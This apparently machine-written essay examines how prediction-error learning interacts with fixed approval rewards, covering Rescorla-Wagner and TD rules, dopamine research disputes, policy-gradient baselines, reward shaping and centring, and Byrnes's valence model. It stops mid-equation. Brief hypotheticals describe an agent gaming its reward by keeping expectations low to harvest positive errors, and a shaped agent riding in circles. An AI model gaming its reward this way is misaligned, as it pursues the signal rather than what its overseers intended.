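# How prediction-error learning makes absolute rewards effectively relative

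## What a prediction error is, and three places a comparison can enter

A reward prediction error is the difference between the reward a learner receives and the reward it expected. Experimental psychologists developed the idea by studying conditioning in animals. Computer scientists built it into reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from a numerical score instead of from worked examples. Neuroscientists later found brain cells whose firing resembles this error. In each case, the learner changes only when the outcome differs from what it expected.

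Suppose an evaluator scores an agent's work on a fixed scale, so that the same work earns the same score regardless of the agent's past work, its expectations or how well others have done. Call this fixed absolute approval. An agent that learns from prediction errors learns only from the gap between the score it receives and the score it expected. It might therefore end up judging itself against its own past, or against the approval it expected, even though the evaluator kept such comparisons out of the scale. Whether it does depends on how far the comparison reaches into the agent.

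### Reward, value and policy

A *reward* is the number a learner receives for an outcome, and training drives the learner to increase it. An animal's rewards may be innate (sugar, water, some social signals) or acquired by association (money, points), according to the encyclopedia article *Reinforcement Learning* (Collins, 2024). A machine's reward is whatever function the designer writes to define the goal.

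*Value* is the learner's estimate of the total future reward that follows from a situation or an action. A situation can have a high value without containing any reward, as a corridor in a maze does if it leads to food. Most algorithms give distant rewards less weight. A reward one step away counts for γ times its size, a reward two steps away for γ² times, and so on, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

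A *policy* is the agent's rule for picking actions. A greedy policy always picks the action with the highest value. With a looser policy, as in Collins's example, you might go to your favourite restaurant nine times in ten and somewhere else the tenth time.

The value estimates have to come from somewhere, and the simplest method is to start with a guess and correct it. If r is the reward that has just arrived and V is the value the learner had stored, the prediction error is δ = r − V, and the learner applies the update

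V ← V + α(r − V)

The arrow means the right-hand side replaces the old V. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets what fraction of the error the learner corrects in each update.

Rescorla and Wagner published a rule of this form in 1972, and it explained some odd results from conditioning experiments. The best known is blocking. A rat first learns that a light predicts food. The experimenter then adds a sound to the light, and food follows the pair as before, but the rat learns almost nothing about the sound. The textbook chapter *Learning to predict* explains how the Rescorla-Wagner rule accounts for this result. The light already fully predicts the food, so r − V is about zero and there is almost no error to learn from.

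### An assistant that earns 8

Suppose an assistant, human or artificial, gets 8 points of approval from its evaluator each time it finishes a task. It starts out expecting 0 points (V = 0) and adjusts its expectation by half of each prediction error (α = 0.5).

| Round | Approval r | V before | Error r − V | V after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 7 |
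| 4 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 7.5 |
| much later | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| approval drops | 6 | 8 | −2 | 7 |
| next round | 6 | 7 | −1 | 6.5 |

The errors run 8, 4, 2, 1 and shrink towards 0, while the approval stays at 8 throughout. V never quite reaches 8, but after ten rounds it is less than a hundredth of a point short. Once the assistant has settled, you can tell from V whether it is receiving 8 or 3, but not from the errors alone.

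Then approval drops to 6, and the first error is −2, even though 6 points is still approval. For an assistant that had settled at 4, the same 6 would have produced an error of +2. So we can't tell from the sign of the error whether the approval is good or bad in itself. If the 6s continue, the errors shrink again and V settles at 6.

### Where the expectation comes from

Writing out the update round by round shows what V consists of. Starting from zero, after n rounds,

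V = α[rₙ + (1 − α)rₙ₋₁ + (1 − α)²rₙ₋₂ + …]

With α = 0.5, the latest score counts for half, the one before it for a quarter, and the one before that for an eighth. After three 8s this gives 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, as in the table (the remaining eighth of the weight is on the starting guess of 0). With a smaller α the weights fall off more slowly, but the assistant's expectation is still a weighted average of its own past scores, with recent ones counting more.

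A *reference point* is the level against which an outcome counts as a gain or a loss. For this assistant, "how I did before" and "the approval I expected" are the same number, and so a single reference point.

They come apart once the learner expects different things in different situations. The usual rule for that is temporal-difference learning, which Sutton and Barto developed in the 1980s. Its prediction error is

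δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the learner's previous situation and s′ is its current one. The new estimate of future reward is the reward just received plus the discounted value of s′, and the error is this new estimate minus the old one. News that a reward is coming can therefore produce an error before the reward arrives.

Suppose each task has two stages, a request and a finished draft, and the verdict on the draft gives 8 points. The span is short enough to treat γ as 1. In the first round, only the verdict produces an error, which is 8, and the value of the draft rises to 4. In the second round, the step from request to draft produces an error of 4, before any approval has arrived, and the value of the request rises to 2. The expectation keeps moving back from the draft to the request until both values reach 8 and neither the draft nor the verdict produces an error. A request that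 arrives unexpectedly can still produce one.

Because value now attaches to situations, a cue can lead the assistant to expect a reward that differs from its recent ones. If easy requests earn 8 and hard ones earn 6, and the assistant can tell them apart, then a 6 on a hard request produces no error, even right after a run of 8s, because the assistant expected a 6.

In that case the expectation is still an average of past scores, calculated separately for each type of request. *Learning to predict* gives an example where the expectation is not an average of past rewards. A barista gets a one-dollar tip from each of two regular customers, who usually come separately. One day they arrive together, and the barista expects two dollars but gets one. The error is −1, even though the two have never left two dollars on a single visit, because the expectation is the sum of two separate forecasts.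 Animals show a similar effect. When experimenters train two cues separately and then present them together with the same single reward, the animals afterwards respond less to each cue, despite having had more rewards than animals that skipped the joint stage.

Expectations can also come from a model of the world, or knowledge of what leads to what. Collins contrasts learners that keep only a running value of what they have experienced with learners that can work out a value in advance, as a person does when comparing two restaurants by price, bus fare and reputation. An assistant with such a model might find out that a new client rarely gives more than 5. It would then expect 5, so a 6 would produce an error of +1. If it had relied on its own record and expected 8, the error would have been −2.

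### Dopamine, and the dispute over it

Much of the interest in prediction errors comes from a discovery about dopamine, a chemical messenger that certain midbrain cells send to many other brain regions. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, reviewed recordings from single dopamine cells in monkeys. In one task, a monkey learned to touch a lever when a light came on to get a drop of fruit juice. Early in training, most of the cells fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, they fired the burst at the light instead and no longer responded to the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the cells' firing fell below its resting rate at the moment the juice was due, more than a second after the light, even though no cue marked that moment. In the temporal-difference rule, δ behaves the same way, including the gradual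 shift from the outcome to the earliest sign of it. The responses appeared in 55 to 80 per cent of the dopamine cells.

Later experiments tested the match quantitatively. If a cell signals r − V, and V is the weighted average above, then its response to a reward should depend negatively on earlier rewards, with weights that decay exponentially for rewards further in the past. Bayer and Glimcher fitted a regression to test this in 2005 and found the decay. Steinberg and colleagues added causal evidence in 2013. They stimulated dopamine cells in rats during a blocking experiment, and the rats learned about the cue that they would otherwise have ignored.

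Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, count the basic finding among the most replicated in neuroscience, but suggest that the field is probably moving to a new paradigm, with the temporal-difference theory either much improved or abandoned. Dopamine cells differ by where they project, and the signals of many do not look like prediction errors. The pattern is clearest in cells that project from the ventral tegmental area, a part of the midbrain, to the ventral striatum. Even there, dopamine ramps up as an animal approaches a reward it fully predicts, and the cells respond when one reward replaces another of similar size. Theorists can explain these results by adjusting the model, but it is harder to explain the finding that dopamine takes part in learning where there is no reward. One proposed successor theory keeps prediction errors but extends them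 beyond value.

The most active dispute is between temporal-difference learning and a model called ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations), which Jeong and colleagues proposed in 2022. A temporal-difference learner predicts forward from cue to reward. An ANCCR learner works backward: when a reward arrives, it updates its estimate of how reliably a given cue came before it. Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) tested the two models against each other in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. They trained mice with an odour that was followed by water three times in four. Some of the mice then also got free water at times when nothing used to happen. These mice licked less in anticipation when they smelled the odour, and their dopamine response to it fell, although water still followed it just as often. Other mice got the same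 extra water, but a new odour came before it. They licked about as much as before in response to the original odour, and their dopamine response to it fell less.

On the forward-looking account, free water raises the value of waiting, so the increase in value from waiting to odour is smaller. A backward-looking measure of contingency is the same for both groups, so it cannot explain the difference. But the temporal-difference account works only if the waiting period is suitably described. One standard version predicts no drop in either group, and another predicts a drop in both. Qian and colleagues could answer that neural networks trained by temporal differences learned a suitable description without anyone handcrafting it.

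A commentary in the same journal issue, *what dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), took the result as reaffirming the prediction-error reading. Defenders of ANCCR call that premature in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*. They argue that mice may treat two odours that both precede water as partly the same, in which case ANCCR would also predict that announced water weakens the original association less.

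An experiment by Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), reported in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, is harder for the standard theory to explain. Mice that had a minute between trials needed about 94 pairings of a tone with sugar water to learn the connection. Mice that had ten minutes between trials needed about 9, so both groups took about the same total time. Standard temporal-difference models treat the learning rate as a free parameter and don't explain why learning per trial should increase in proportion to the time between trials. When only half the trials ended in a reward, the dopamine response to the tone emerged after about 25 unrewarded trials, but the dip at the missing reward emerged only after about 107. Under the standard theory, the two should develop together or the dip should come first. Burke and colleagues acknowledge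 that a modified version, in which the animal learns the timing of the reward later than the association, might explain the delay.

The two sides agree on the classic recordings but disagree about what computation produces them. This makes "the brain runs on prediction errors" a weak basis for any firm conclusion about what people want. The assistant's arithmetic follows from the update rule, so it holds however the dispute about neurons is resolved.

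### The reward slot in brain-like AI

Engineers who build a machine that learns by such a rule have to choose its reward. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Steven Byrnes discusses brain-like AGI, a hypothetical future AI of general ability that would learn as he thinks the human brain does. It would use reinforcement learning with a model of the world, and have one component that chooses actions and another that estimates value. Programmers could write any reward function they want into its source code, and Byrnes considers this choice by far their most important way to steer which goals the system develops.

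He looks to human social instincts for ideas. One is what he calls Approval Reward, a proposed innate reward that people get when someone who matters to them feels good about them. He does not propose copying all of these instincts, and would probably leave out status-seeking, among other things. A designer with similar worries might use approval on a fixed scale as the reward, hoping for a system that cares about doing well by people but has no wish to outdo others or its own past self. Whether that hope is reasonable depends as much on the learning rule as on the scale.

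### Learning signal, stored value, pursuit

The comparison may enter only the learning signal. Every error in the table is relative to a prediction, but learning from these errors brings V to 8, the actual level of approval. If the assistant then has to choose between a way of working that has earned 8 and one that has earned 6, a greedy policy uses the learned values and picks the first, even though neither still produces errors.

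The result is different if the comparison enters the stored value. Suppose an assistant stores each score as its position between the lowest and highest scores that client tends to give. One client gives 6 or 8, and another gives 1 or 3. The best work for either client now has the same stored value, and a 3 from the stingy client outranks a 6 from the generous one. More experience with the same two clients will not correct this, because the stored values already match the rescaled scores exactly, so there is no prediction error left to change them.

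Or the comparison may become something the agent feels or pursues. A person may be pleased with a 6 after a run of 4s and disappointed by a 6 after a run of 8s, while knowing that the two rewards are equal. An agent may also act on the error directly. Schultz and colleagues describe a simple strategy in which the agent repeats an action while δ is positive and switches to a random new one when δ is zero or less. This strategy accounts for how bees forage on flowers with variable yields. An assistant following this rule would abandon a way of working that earned it 8 points as soon as it had come to expect 8.

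An agent that wanted positive errors for their own sake would be even stranger. Each update changes V by α times the error, so the errors sum to the total change in V divided by α. If V starts at 0 and approaches 8, with α at 0.5, the sum approaches 16 and stays there, however many more rounds the assistant earns 8. Further rounds therefore give an agent that pursues errors almost nothing, while an agent that pursues approval gains 8 from each. The agent that pursues errors has a motive to make its approval rise indefinitely or to keep its own expectations low.

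These possibilities need not go together. A learner could store levels accurately and still feel only the changes.

Comparison with other people is a fourth kind of comparison, and none of these three produces it by itself. The expression r − V contains only the agent's own reward and expectation. An assistant might learn that a colleague's score on the same task predicts its own, and then the colleague's 9 would raise its expectation to 9 and turn an 8 into an error of −1. But the 9 matters here only as a forecast, so the assistant would learn to ignore it if it proved unreliable, whereas envy does not go away so easily. To care about rank itself, an agent needs either a reward that depends on how others did, as when a teacher grades on a curve, or a separate drive for status.

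## The view that expectation cancels out and approval keeps its absolute value

Two assistants do the same work for the same evaluator, and each earns 8 points a round. The first expects 0 because it used to work for a harsh client, and the second expects 16 because it used to work for a lavish one. Their first errors are +8 and −8, but with α at 0.5 their expectations are less than 0.02 apart after ten rounds, on either side of 8. Any two such learners that receive the same scores converge, because each update multiplies the gap between their expectations by 1 − α. Their histories affect the errors along the way but not the value they end up with.

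The simplest argument that the comparison in a prediction error cancels out is that the agent chooses by V, which has stored the levels 8 and 6. The agent therefore still prefers the 8 after the errors that produced this preference have disappeared. Similarly, the mercury in a thermometer moves only while its temperature differs from the room's, but once it stops, you can read the room's temperature from its level.

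Expectations do affect what a learner tries while it is still learning. In a standard test, a program chooses repeatedly among ten options whose true average rewards are scattered around 0. If it starts out expecting 5 from every option, each reward falls short and it moves on to another, so it tries all ten several times before its estimates settle. A program that starts at 0 and always takes the option with the highest estimate finds the best option in only about a third of the problems. In the rest, its first tries of the best option went badly by chance and it never went back. Similarly, an assistant might fail to prefer 8 to 6 because it never found out that it could earn 8, which more sampling would fix.

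### Subtracting a baseline

Some algorithms store no values and adjust the policy directly, making an action more likely after a good reward and less likely after a bad one. It is less obvious that the comparison cancels out in these algorithms, because they have no V to store the reward level. Engineers also usually subtract a baseline from the reward before each update, as they often do when training language models, so the policy responds only to how far the reward was above or below the baseline.

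Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, proved that on average the baseline makes no difference to the direction in which the policy moves. The argument takes a few lines. Let π(a) be the probability that the policy picks action a, let q(a) be the average reward for that action, and let θ be any adjustable number inside the policy. The expected reward is

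J = Σ π(a) q(a)

where Σ means a sum over all the actions. To increase J, the learner needs to know how J changes as θ changes, which is Σ q(a) ∂π(a)/∂θ. It can't calculate this, because it doesn't know q. But it can try an action, see the reward r, and change θ in proportion to

r × ∂ln π(a)/∂θ

By the rule for differentiating logarithms, ∂ln π(a)/∂θ equals ∂π(a)/∂θ divided by π(a). Since the learner tries action a with probability π(a), the two factors of π(a) cancel, and the average change over many tries is proportional to Σ q(a) ∂π(a)/∂θ, as required. Now subtract a baseline b from every reward. The average changes by

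−b Σ ∂π(a)/∂θ = −b ∂(Σ π(a))/∂θ = −b ∂(1)/∂θ = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. A policy can't make every action more likely at once, so a constant added to every reward has nothing to push on.

The proof requires that the baseline not depend on the action the agent has just chosen, though it may depend on the situation and the agent's past. One of Williams's examples is a running average of earlier rewards that gives recent ones more weight, which is the same formula as the assistant's V. The result therefore covers an agent that scores each piece of work against its own recent record. Williams also assumes that the rule for assigning rewards and the mix of tasks stay the same. A fixed approval scale keeps the rule the same, but the mix of tasks may still change.

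Suppose the assistant chooses between a careful method that earns a reward of 8 and a quick method that earns 6, with equal probability at first. It keeps a preference score for each method and picks a method with probability proportional to e raised to the power of that method's score. With a step size of 0.1, a single try changes the careful method's score as follows.

| Baseline | After trying the careful method (8) | After trying the quick method (6) | Average change |
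|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.4 | −0.3 | +0.05 |
| 7 | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| 8 | 0 | +0.1 | +0.05 |
| 1,000 | −49.6 | +49.7 | +0.05 |

With a baseline of 8, the assistant expects high approval. It learns nothing from another 8, but a 6 shifts it towards the careful method. The average change is the same as it would be with a baseline of 0.

The updates from single tries differ greatly, however. With a baseline of 0, one try of the quick method lowers the probability of the careful one from 50 to 35 per cent, because the quick method's reward of 6 is positive. With a baseline of 7, one try of either method raises the probability of the careful one to about 52 per cent. Both assistants should eventually learn to prefer the careful method, but the one with a baseline of 0 could spend a long time on the quick method after an unlucky start. So equal average updates don't guarantee that two agents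 will perform equally well after the same amount of training.

Williams's analysis gave no grounds for preferring one baseline to another, and he reported only a general belief that comparing rewards with past ones works better. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) cites a later demonstration by Sutton and Barto. Their program, a gradient bandit, learned preference scores by the rule in the table and chose among ten options whose average rewards were scattered around +4. With the running average as its baseline, it learned just as well as it would have with rewards scattered around 0, but with the baseline fixed at 0 it learned much more slowly.

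In these examples, the assistant learns that the careful method is worth 2 points more than the quick one on the evaluator's scale, which is all it needs to choose between them. If the evaluator added 100 points to both methods, the average update would be the same. The policy doesn't contain the number 8 or any other record of the overall level, so in this case "absolute" can only mean that the preference doesn't depend on the agent's history.

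Ignoring Williams's condition also breaks the cancellation. Suppose the assistant compares careful work with its record for careful work, and quick work with its record for quick work. The baselines are then 8 and 6, every difference is zero, and the policy never moves from fifty-fifty. A learner that stores values can safely make this comparison because it uses the records to choose, but for a learner that only adjusts a policy, the comparison keeps it from learning a preference.

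### Adding up the errors

Most tasks take several steps, and the prediction errors along the way depend on the agent's guesses about the situations it passes through. Some of these guesses will be wrong, so you might worry that an agent guided by prediction errors would be drawn towards situations it overrates.

To see why it needn't be, hold the estimates V fixed and follow the agent through the situations s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on until the task ends. With the steps numbered, the temporal-difference error is

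δₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Discount each error by when it occurs, and add them up:

δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + … = (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …) − V(s₀)

Every intermediate value estimate appears twice in this sum, with a plus sign when the agent arrives in a situation and a minus sign when it leaves, so the two cancel. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. The only estimate left is the one for the starting situation, because a finished task has a value of zero. On average, then, the discounted errors add up to the true value of the starting situation under the agent's policy, minus its estimated value.

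The assistant that receives a request, writes a draft and gets a verdict can serve as an example, with γ = 0.9. It values the request at 5, a careful draft at 7 and a quick draft at 9, but the careful draft gets an approval of 8 and the quick one gets 6. If the assistant writes the careful draft, its errors are 0.9 × 7 − 5 = 1.3 and 8 − 7 = 1, and their discounted sum is 1.3 + 0.9 = 2.2. If it writes the quick draft, its errors are 0.9 × 9 − 5 = 3.1 and 6 − 9 = −3, and their discounted sum is 3.1 − 2.7 = 0.4. The overestimate of the quick draft cancels out, and the two sums differ by 1.8, which is the 2-point difference in approval discounted by one step.

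V(s₀) is the same whatever the agent does next. So if its estimates were frozen, an agent that maximised the discounted sum of its prediction errors would act exactly like one that maximised discounted approval.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved a more general version of this. They were studying reward shaping, in which a designer adds extra rewards to guide a learner towards its goal. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number, the potential, to each situation, and add

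F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward whenever the agent moves from s to s′. The best policy for the new rewards is also the best policy for the old ones. A prediction error under frozen estimates is the ordinary reward plus a term of this form, with V as the potential. The theorem therefore covers an agent that receives its errors as its reward.

A bonus without a matching penalty can teach the wrong behaviour. In one early experiment, a simulated cyclist received extra reward for moving towards a goal and no penalty for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles. Under the formula for F, the penalty for moving away would have been about as large as the bonus for moving closer. A reward for improvement that ignores decline can likewise be collected repeatedly without any overall improvement.

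Ng, Harada and Russell also showed that, apart from rescaling the rewards by a positive number and shifting them by a constant, only their formula is guaranteed to preserve the best policy when we know nothing more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends this by characterising all the changes to a reward function that preserve its optimal policies. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, Devlin and Kudenko (2012) extended the theorem to potentials that change over time, which matters for a learner whose expectations keep changing. The cancellation still works as long as the agent loses the same amount on leaving a situation as it gained on arriving.

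The same notes mention a result by Wiewiora (2003) that a designer can get the benefits of shaping without changing the reward, by adding the potential to the learner's starting estimates. This kind of extra reward therefore works like a different initial expectation, and in the case of the two assistants with different pasts, the difference in initial expectations wore off.

This argument assumes that the agent's choices don't change V(s₀). If they did, an agent that pursued positive errors could again gain by keeping its expectations low, but an agent that uses errors only to correct its estimates would have no reason to try.

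### Centring the reward on its own average

Naik and colleagues deliberately subtract the agent's own average reward from every reward. They work with tasks that never end, such as running a queue, where the total future reward can become very large. An assistant that receives 8 points a round forever, with a discount factor γ of 0.99, has a total discounted reward of 8/(1 − 0.99) = 800. If one situation is 2 points better than another, the learner has to distinguish values of about 800 and 802, and a small error in estimating the 800 can hide the difference.

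In general, if r̄ is the average reward per step under the agent's policy, the value of a situation is

V(s) = r̄/(1 − γ) + (a part specific to s)

The first part is the same in every situation, so it doesn't affect the choice of action. Naik and colleagues illustrate this with three situations, A, B and C, that repeat in a cycle. Moving from A to B earns 3 points and the other moves earn nothing, so the average is 1 point a step. With γ at 0.99, the values of A, B and C are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. Subtracting the common 100 leaves 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01, which makes it much easier to see that A is the best place to be.

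Their simplest method keeps a running average of past rewards and subtracts it from each new one. A refined method updates the average with the prediction error, which helps when the agent is learning about one policy while following another. They tested the refined method on a queuing problem in which jobs with priorities of 1, 2, 4 or 8 arrive at a group of servers, and the agent accepts or rejects each one. Accepting a job earns a reward proportional to its priority, and rejecting it earns nothing. A server that takes a low-priority job may not be free for a higher-priority one.

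Over 50 runs, the centred agent earned at least as much reward as the standard agent at every discount factor. Only the standard agent did worse as γ approached 1. Near the end of training with γ at 0.99, the highest action values in the situations the agents met had a magnitude of about 268 for the standard agent and 0.42 for the centred one. With γ at 0.999, the magnitudes were about 1,434 and 0.51.

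Naik and colleagues then added a constant to every reward in the problem, using −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8. In a task that never ends, such a shift can't change which policy is best. But the standard agent learned at quite different rates in the five versions, while the centred agent learned at much the same rate in all of them. The pattern was similar in other small simulated tasks, such as balancing a pendulum and catching falling fruit.

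The centred agent registers every reward as better or worse than its own average, which makes it about as relative as a learner can be. It still does at least as well on the original measure, the reward it collects, as an agent that makes no such comparison. It also keeps the average as a separate number, so it can recover the full value of a situation by dividing that average by 1 − γ and adding the part specific to the situation.

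A mistaken average need not distort the agent's preferences. In one experiment, the agent followed one policy while learning about another that earned less, at 0.25 points a step. With the simple method, its running average settled at around 0.5, about 0.25 too high. With γ at 0.99, an error of 0.25 shifts the value of every situation by the same 25 points. The stored values are then far off, but their order and the differences between them stay the same.

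### When the agent decides how long the task lasts

Adding or subtracting a constant from every reward can change which policy is best if the agent can end the task. Naik and colleagues give the example of an agent that moves around a grid and receives −1 on every step until it reaches a goal, so the best policy is to get there as fast as possible. If we subtract the average reward of −1, every reward becomes 0, and the agent has no reason to reach the goal.

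The problem could be worse for the assistant. Suppose it can close a conversation at any time, and each further round earns 6 points. Going by the raw scores, it should continue as long as it can. If it is used to 8 points a round and subtracts 8 from each score, every round counts as −2, and it should close the conversation immediately. If it is used to 4, every round counts as +2, and it should continue again. The evaluator's scale is the same in all three cases, but the assistant's past has changed which action is best.

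In a task that never ends, subtracting 8 points on each step is a form of shaping, so the shaping theorem guarantees that it doesn't change which policy is best. With γ at 0.99, if every situation has a potential of 800, the shaping formula adds 0.99 × 800 − 800 = −8 on each step. The guarantee doesn't extend to tasks that can end, because a finished task has a potential of 0 and proper shaping would subtract the full 800 on the last step. Centring leaves out this larger subtraction, which makes ending the task look better than it is.

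This problem arises when an algorithm subtracts an expectation from the reward at every step and treats the result as the new reward. Williams's baseline avoids it because, in his version for longer tasks, the agent receives one reward at the end and the algorithm subtracts the baseline once, however many steps the task took. Ordinary temporal-difference errors avoid it because the rule compares each reward with the values of actual situations and gives the finished state a value of 0.

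### The average as the price of time

Even an agent that only tries to get as much absolute approval as possible has a good reason to compare a task with its own average reward, because time spent on one task can't be spent on others.

Suppose the assistant moves from client to client. With each new client it earns 10 points in the first hour, then 9, 6, 4 and 2 as the easy improvements run out. Finding the next client takes time and earns nothing. The table shows its long-run average points per hour if it always stayed with each client for a given number of hours.

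| Hours with each client | Points per client | Points per hour if the move takes one hour | Points per hour if the move takes three hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5.00 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 19 | 6.33 | 3.80 |
| 3 | 25 | 6.25 | 4.17 |
| 4 | 29 | 5.80 | 4.14 |
| 5 | 31 | 5.17 | 3.88 |

If the move takes an hour, the assistant should leave after two hours, because a third hour would earn 6 points and its time earns 6.33 points an hour on average. If the move takes three hours, the average is lower, so the assistant should stay for the hour worth 6 and leave before the hour worth 4. The ecologist Eric Charnov derived this rule in 1976 for animals that feed in patches. An animal should leave a patch when it yields less than the long-run average. Niv, Daw, Joel and Dayan (2007) applied the same idea to how fast an animal works. The animal loses the average reward per second for every second it delays,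 so it should work faster when rewards are plentiful.

The average matters to this assistant only as an estimate of what it could earn elsewhere, although its behaviour looks much like that of an assistant that has become spoilt. It accepts 6 points from a client in a poor environment and refuses the same 6 in a rich one. We could test this by telling the assistant that moves will take three hours from now on. If it cares only about approval, it should start accepting the third hour immediately, even though its past average is still 6.33, whereas an agent that wanted to beat its own record for its own sake would still refuse it.

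### An error that the learner can't predict away

All of these arguments need V to be able to catch up with the reward. In *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), the neuroscientist A. David Redish described what happens when it can't. Drugs such as cocaine raise dopamine by a chemical route, whatever the user expected. If dopamine signals prediction errors, the drug produces a positive error every time. Leaving aside some details about delays, Redish's rule is

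δ = max[r + γV(s′) − V(s) + D, D]

where D is the drug's direct effect and max means the larger of the two quantities. The error can therefore never fall below D.

Suppose a drug has an ordinary reward of 8 and a D of 2, and that α is 0.5 as before. Starting from 0, the value rises to 5, 7.5 and 8.75, much as it would for any reward. After that, the floor keeps the error at 2, so every dose adds another point to the value, which reaches about 106 after a hundred doses. Without the floor, the value would have settled at 10, and the drug would have acted like a slightly larger ordinary reward. The value grows without limit because learning can't reduce the error to zero, and the size of the error hardly matters.

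Redish's model predicts that blocking will fail if a drug always produces a positive error, because that error would still drive learning about a new cue. Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler tested this in 2007 with rats that gave themselves cocaine. One group first learned that a tone went with the drug, and then both groups received the tone and a light together. The light later worked as a reward in its own right only for the group without the earlier training. Blocking had therefore occurred, contrary to the model's prediction, which suggests that the rats' brains could predict the effect of cocaine at least in part.

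The model is a useful contrast whether or not it describes addiction correctly. An evaluator's score reaches the assistant only through r, and the rule subtracts the expectation from all of r. Expectation would fail to cancel approval in the way Redish describes only if approval also directly affected the error signal.

### Byrnes's model and its zero point

Byrnes's account of the human brain shows how steady approval might stay motivating. In *Valence series 1. Introduction*, he proposes that the brain has innate drives that act as its reward function, and a learned system that judges whether an idea is good or bad. That judgement is a single signal, which he calls valence. If the thought of opening the window has positive valence, it stays and you may get up and do it. If the valence is negative, the brain drops the thought and comes up with another, partly at random. Byrnes compares this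 to a bacterium that keeps swimming in the same direction while things are going well and otherwise turns in a random new direction.

Valence is different from pleasure. You may go upstairs for a sweater because you want to be warm, without enjoying the stairs. The thought of going has positive valence because it includes the warmth to come. Byrnes calls a separate signal, roughly pleasure or displeasure, "hedonic tone". He proposes that valence is a weighted average of hedonic tone and a guess based on past learning. When the guess has most of the weight, as it might when you work on a maths problem in your head, later guesses correct earlier ones, as in temporal-difference learning. When hedonic tone has most of the weight, the current level of pleasure corrects the guess directly.

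Suppose you spend ten seconds enjoying a massage. Your pleasure stays at about the same level throughout, and the brain moves the value of your thoughts towards that level. The correction shrinks as the value approaches its target, as it did for the assistant, but the value ends up high. If you then think about getting a massage next week, that thought overlaps with the ones you had during this massage, so it inherits some of their value and attracts you. Byrnes thinks evidence that other people like or admire us also produces positive hedonic tone. On this account, someone who enjoys steady approval would learn to value it at its full level, even after it stops being surprising.

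In Byrnes's model, however, adding a constant to every valence changes behavior, because the sign of each valence matters as well as the differences between them. In the gradient bandit, only the differences between preference scores matter, so you could add 1,000 to every score without changing what the program does. Byrnes suggests that if the valence of every thought shifts down, the result looks a lot like depression, since the brain throws out one plan after another. If it shifts up, the result looks like mania. He offers both ideas as hypotheses.

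The zero point matters here for much the same reason as it does when an agent can end its task. The brain considers one plan at a time and decides whether to keep it or look for another, which is the same decision the assistant faces with a client. Below zero, looking for another plan is the better option. If the zero point is fixed, a plan that promises 6 points of approval has positive valence whether the person is used to 4 or 8. If the zero point follows the person's average, someone used to 8 will drop the plan, even if their brain has correctly stored its value as 6. Expectation would then affect the choice despite having cancelled out of the learning rule.

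Byrnes is more confident about valence than about hedonic tone. When he set out the details of hedonic tone, he gave perhaps a 30 per cent chance that they would seem importantly wrong to him within a year or two. One reader objected that an innate circuit couldn't possibly recognise an email from a close friend, though people clearly enjoy getting one. Byrnes replied that many of the circuit's inputs come from learned predictors. This helps with the objection, but it also means that a fixed reward function needn't give fixed rewards. The rule that turns the inputs into pleasure may stay the same for life, while the pleasure of a particular compliment changes as learning changes the inputs. If one of those inputs reflects how much approval the person expected, the reward is already relative before any prediction error is calculated, and none of the cancellations above would remove the comparison.

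## The view that values are stored relative to their context

The brain could use adaptive coding to make a reward relative before computing any prediction error. Adaptive coding rescales each reward to suit the rewards common in its current context. The assistant that stored each score by its position in a client's range rescaled scores in the same way, and more experience could not correct its values. In most experiments, a context is a set of options that people always see together.

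### Why a neuron would rescale

A neuron signals by firing spikes, and it can fire only so many in a given time. *Is the whole the sum of its parts?*, a study of how people value bundles of goods, points out that the same brain system has to handle choosing a house and choosing a dish in a restaurant. Suppose a neuron can fire between 0 and 10 spikes in that time. If it covers everything from $0 to $500,000 evenly, each extra spike stands for $50,000, and every dish on the menu gets the same response. If it covers only $10 to $30 while you are in the restaurant, each extra spike stands for $2, and most dishes get different responses.

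The drawback is that a given response no longer has a fixed meaning. Five spikes stand for $20 in the restaurant and $250,000 at the estate agent's, so other cells can't decode the price from the spikes without information about the context.

Tobler, Fiorillo and Schultz (2005), in *Adaptive Coding of Reward Value by Dopamine Neurons*, recorded this kind of rescaling in two monkeys. One monkey saw a picture and had an even chance of getting juice two seconds later. The amount was 0.05, 0.15 or 0.5 ml, depending on the picture. When juice came, the dopamine cells responded almost identically to all three amounts. An ordinary prediction error would have been ten times larger for the largest amount than for the smallest, since the monkey expected half of each amount on average. When juice arrived without a picture, most of the cells fired more for 0.5 ml than for 0.05 ml, so they had not simply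 reached their limit.

In the other monkey, 0.15 ml of juice raised the cells' firing when the alternative was 0.05 ml and lowered it when the alternative was 0.5 ml. The cells' response therefore looks roughly like

δ = (r − V)/σ

where σ measures how far apart the likely rewards are. Tobler and colleagues could not determine exactly which feature of the prediction sets σ.

A learner that divides the error by σ still stores absolute values. With the update V ← V + α(r − V)/σ, it takes larger steps when the rewards are close together and smaller steps when they are far apart, but V still settles around the average reward. A learner that gets 1 or 2 points equally often comes to expect about 1.5, whatever σ is. The recordings fit this, because the cells responded more strongly to pictures that predicted more juice. Information about the absolute amount had therefore reached them by the time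 the picture appeared.

For the stored values to become relative, the rescaling has to change the reward before the learner subtracts its expectation. The update is then

V ← V + α(R − V)

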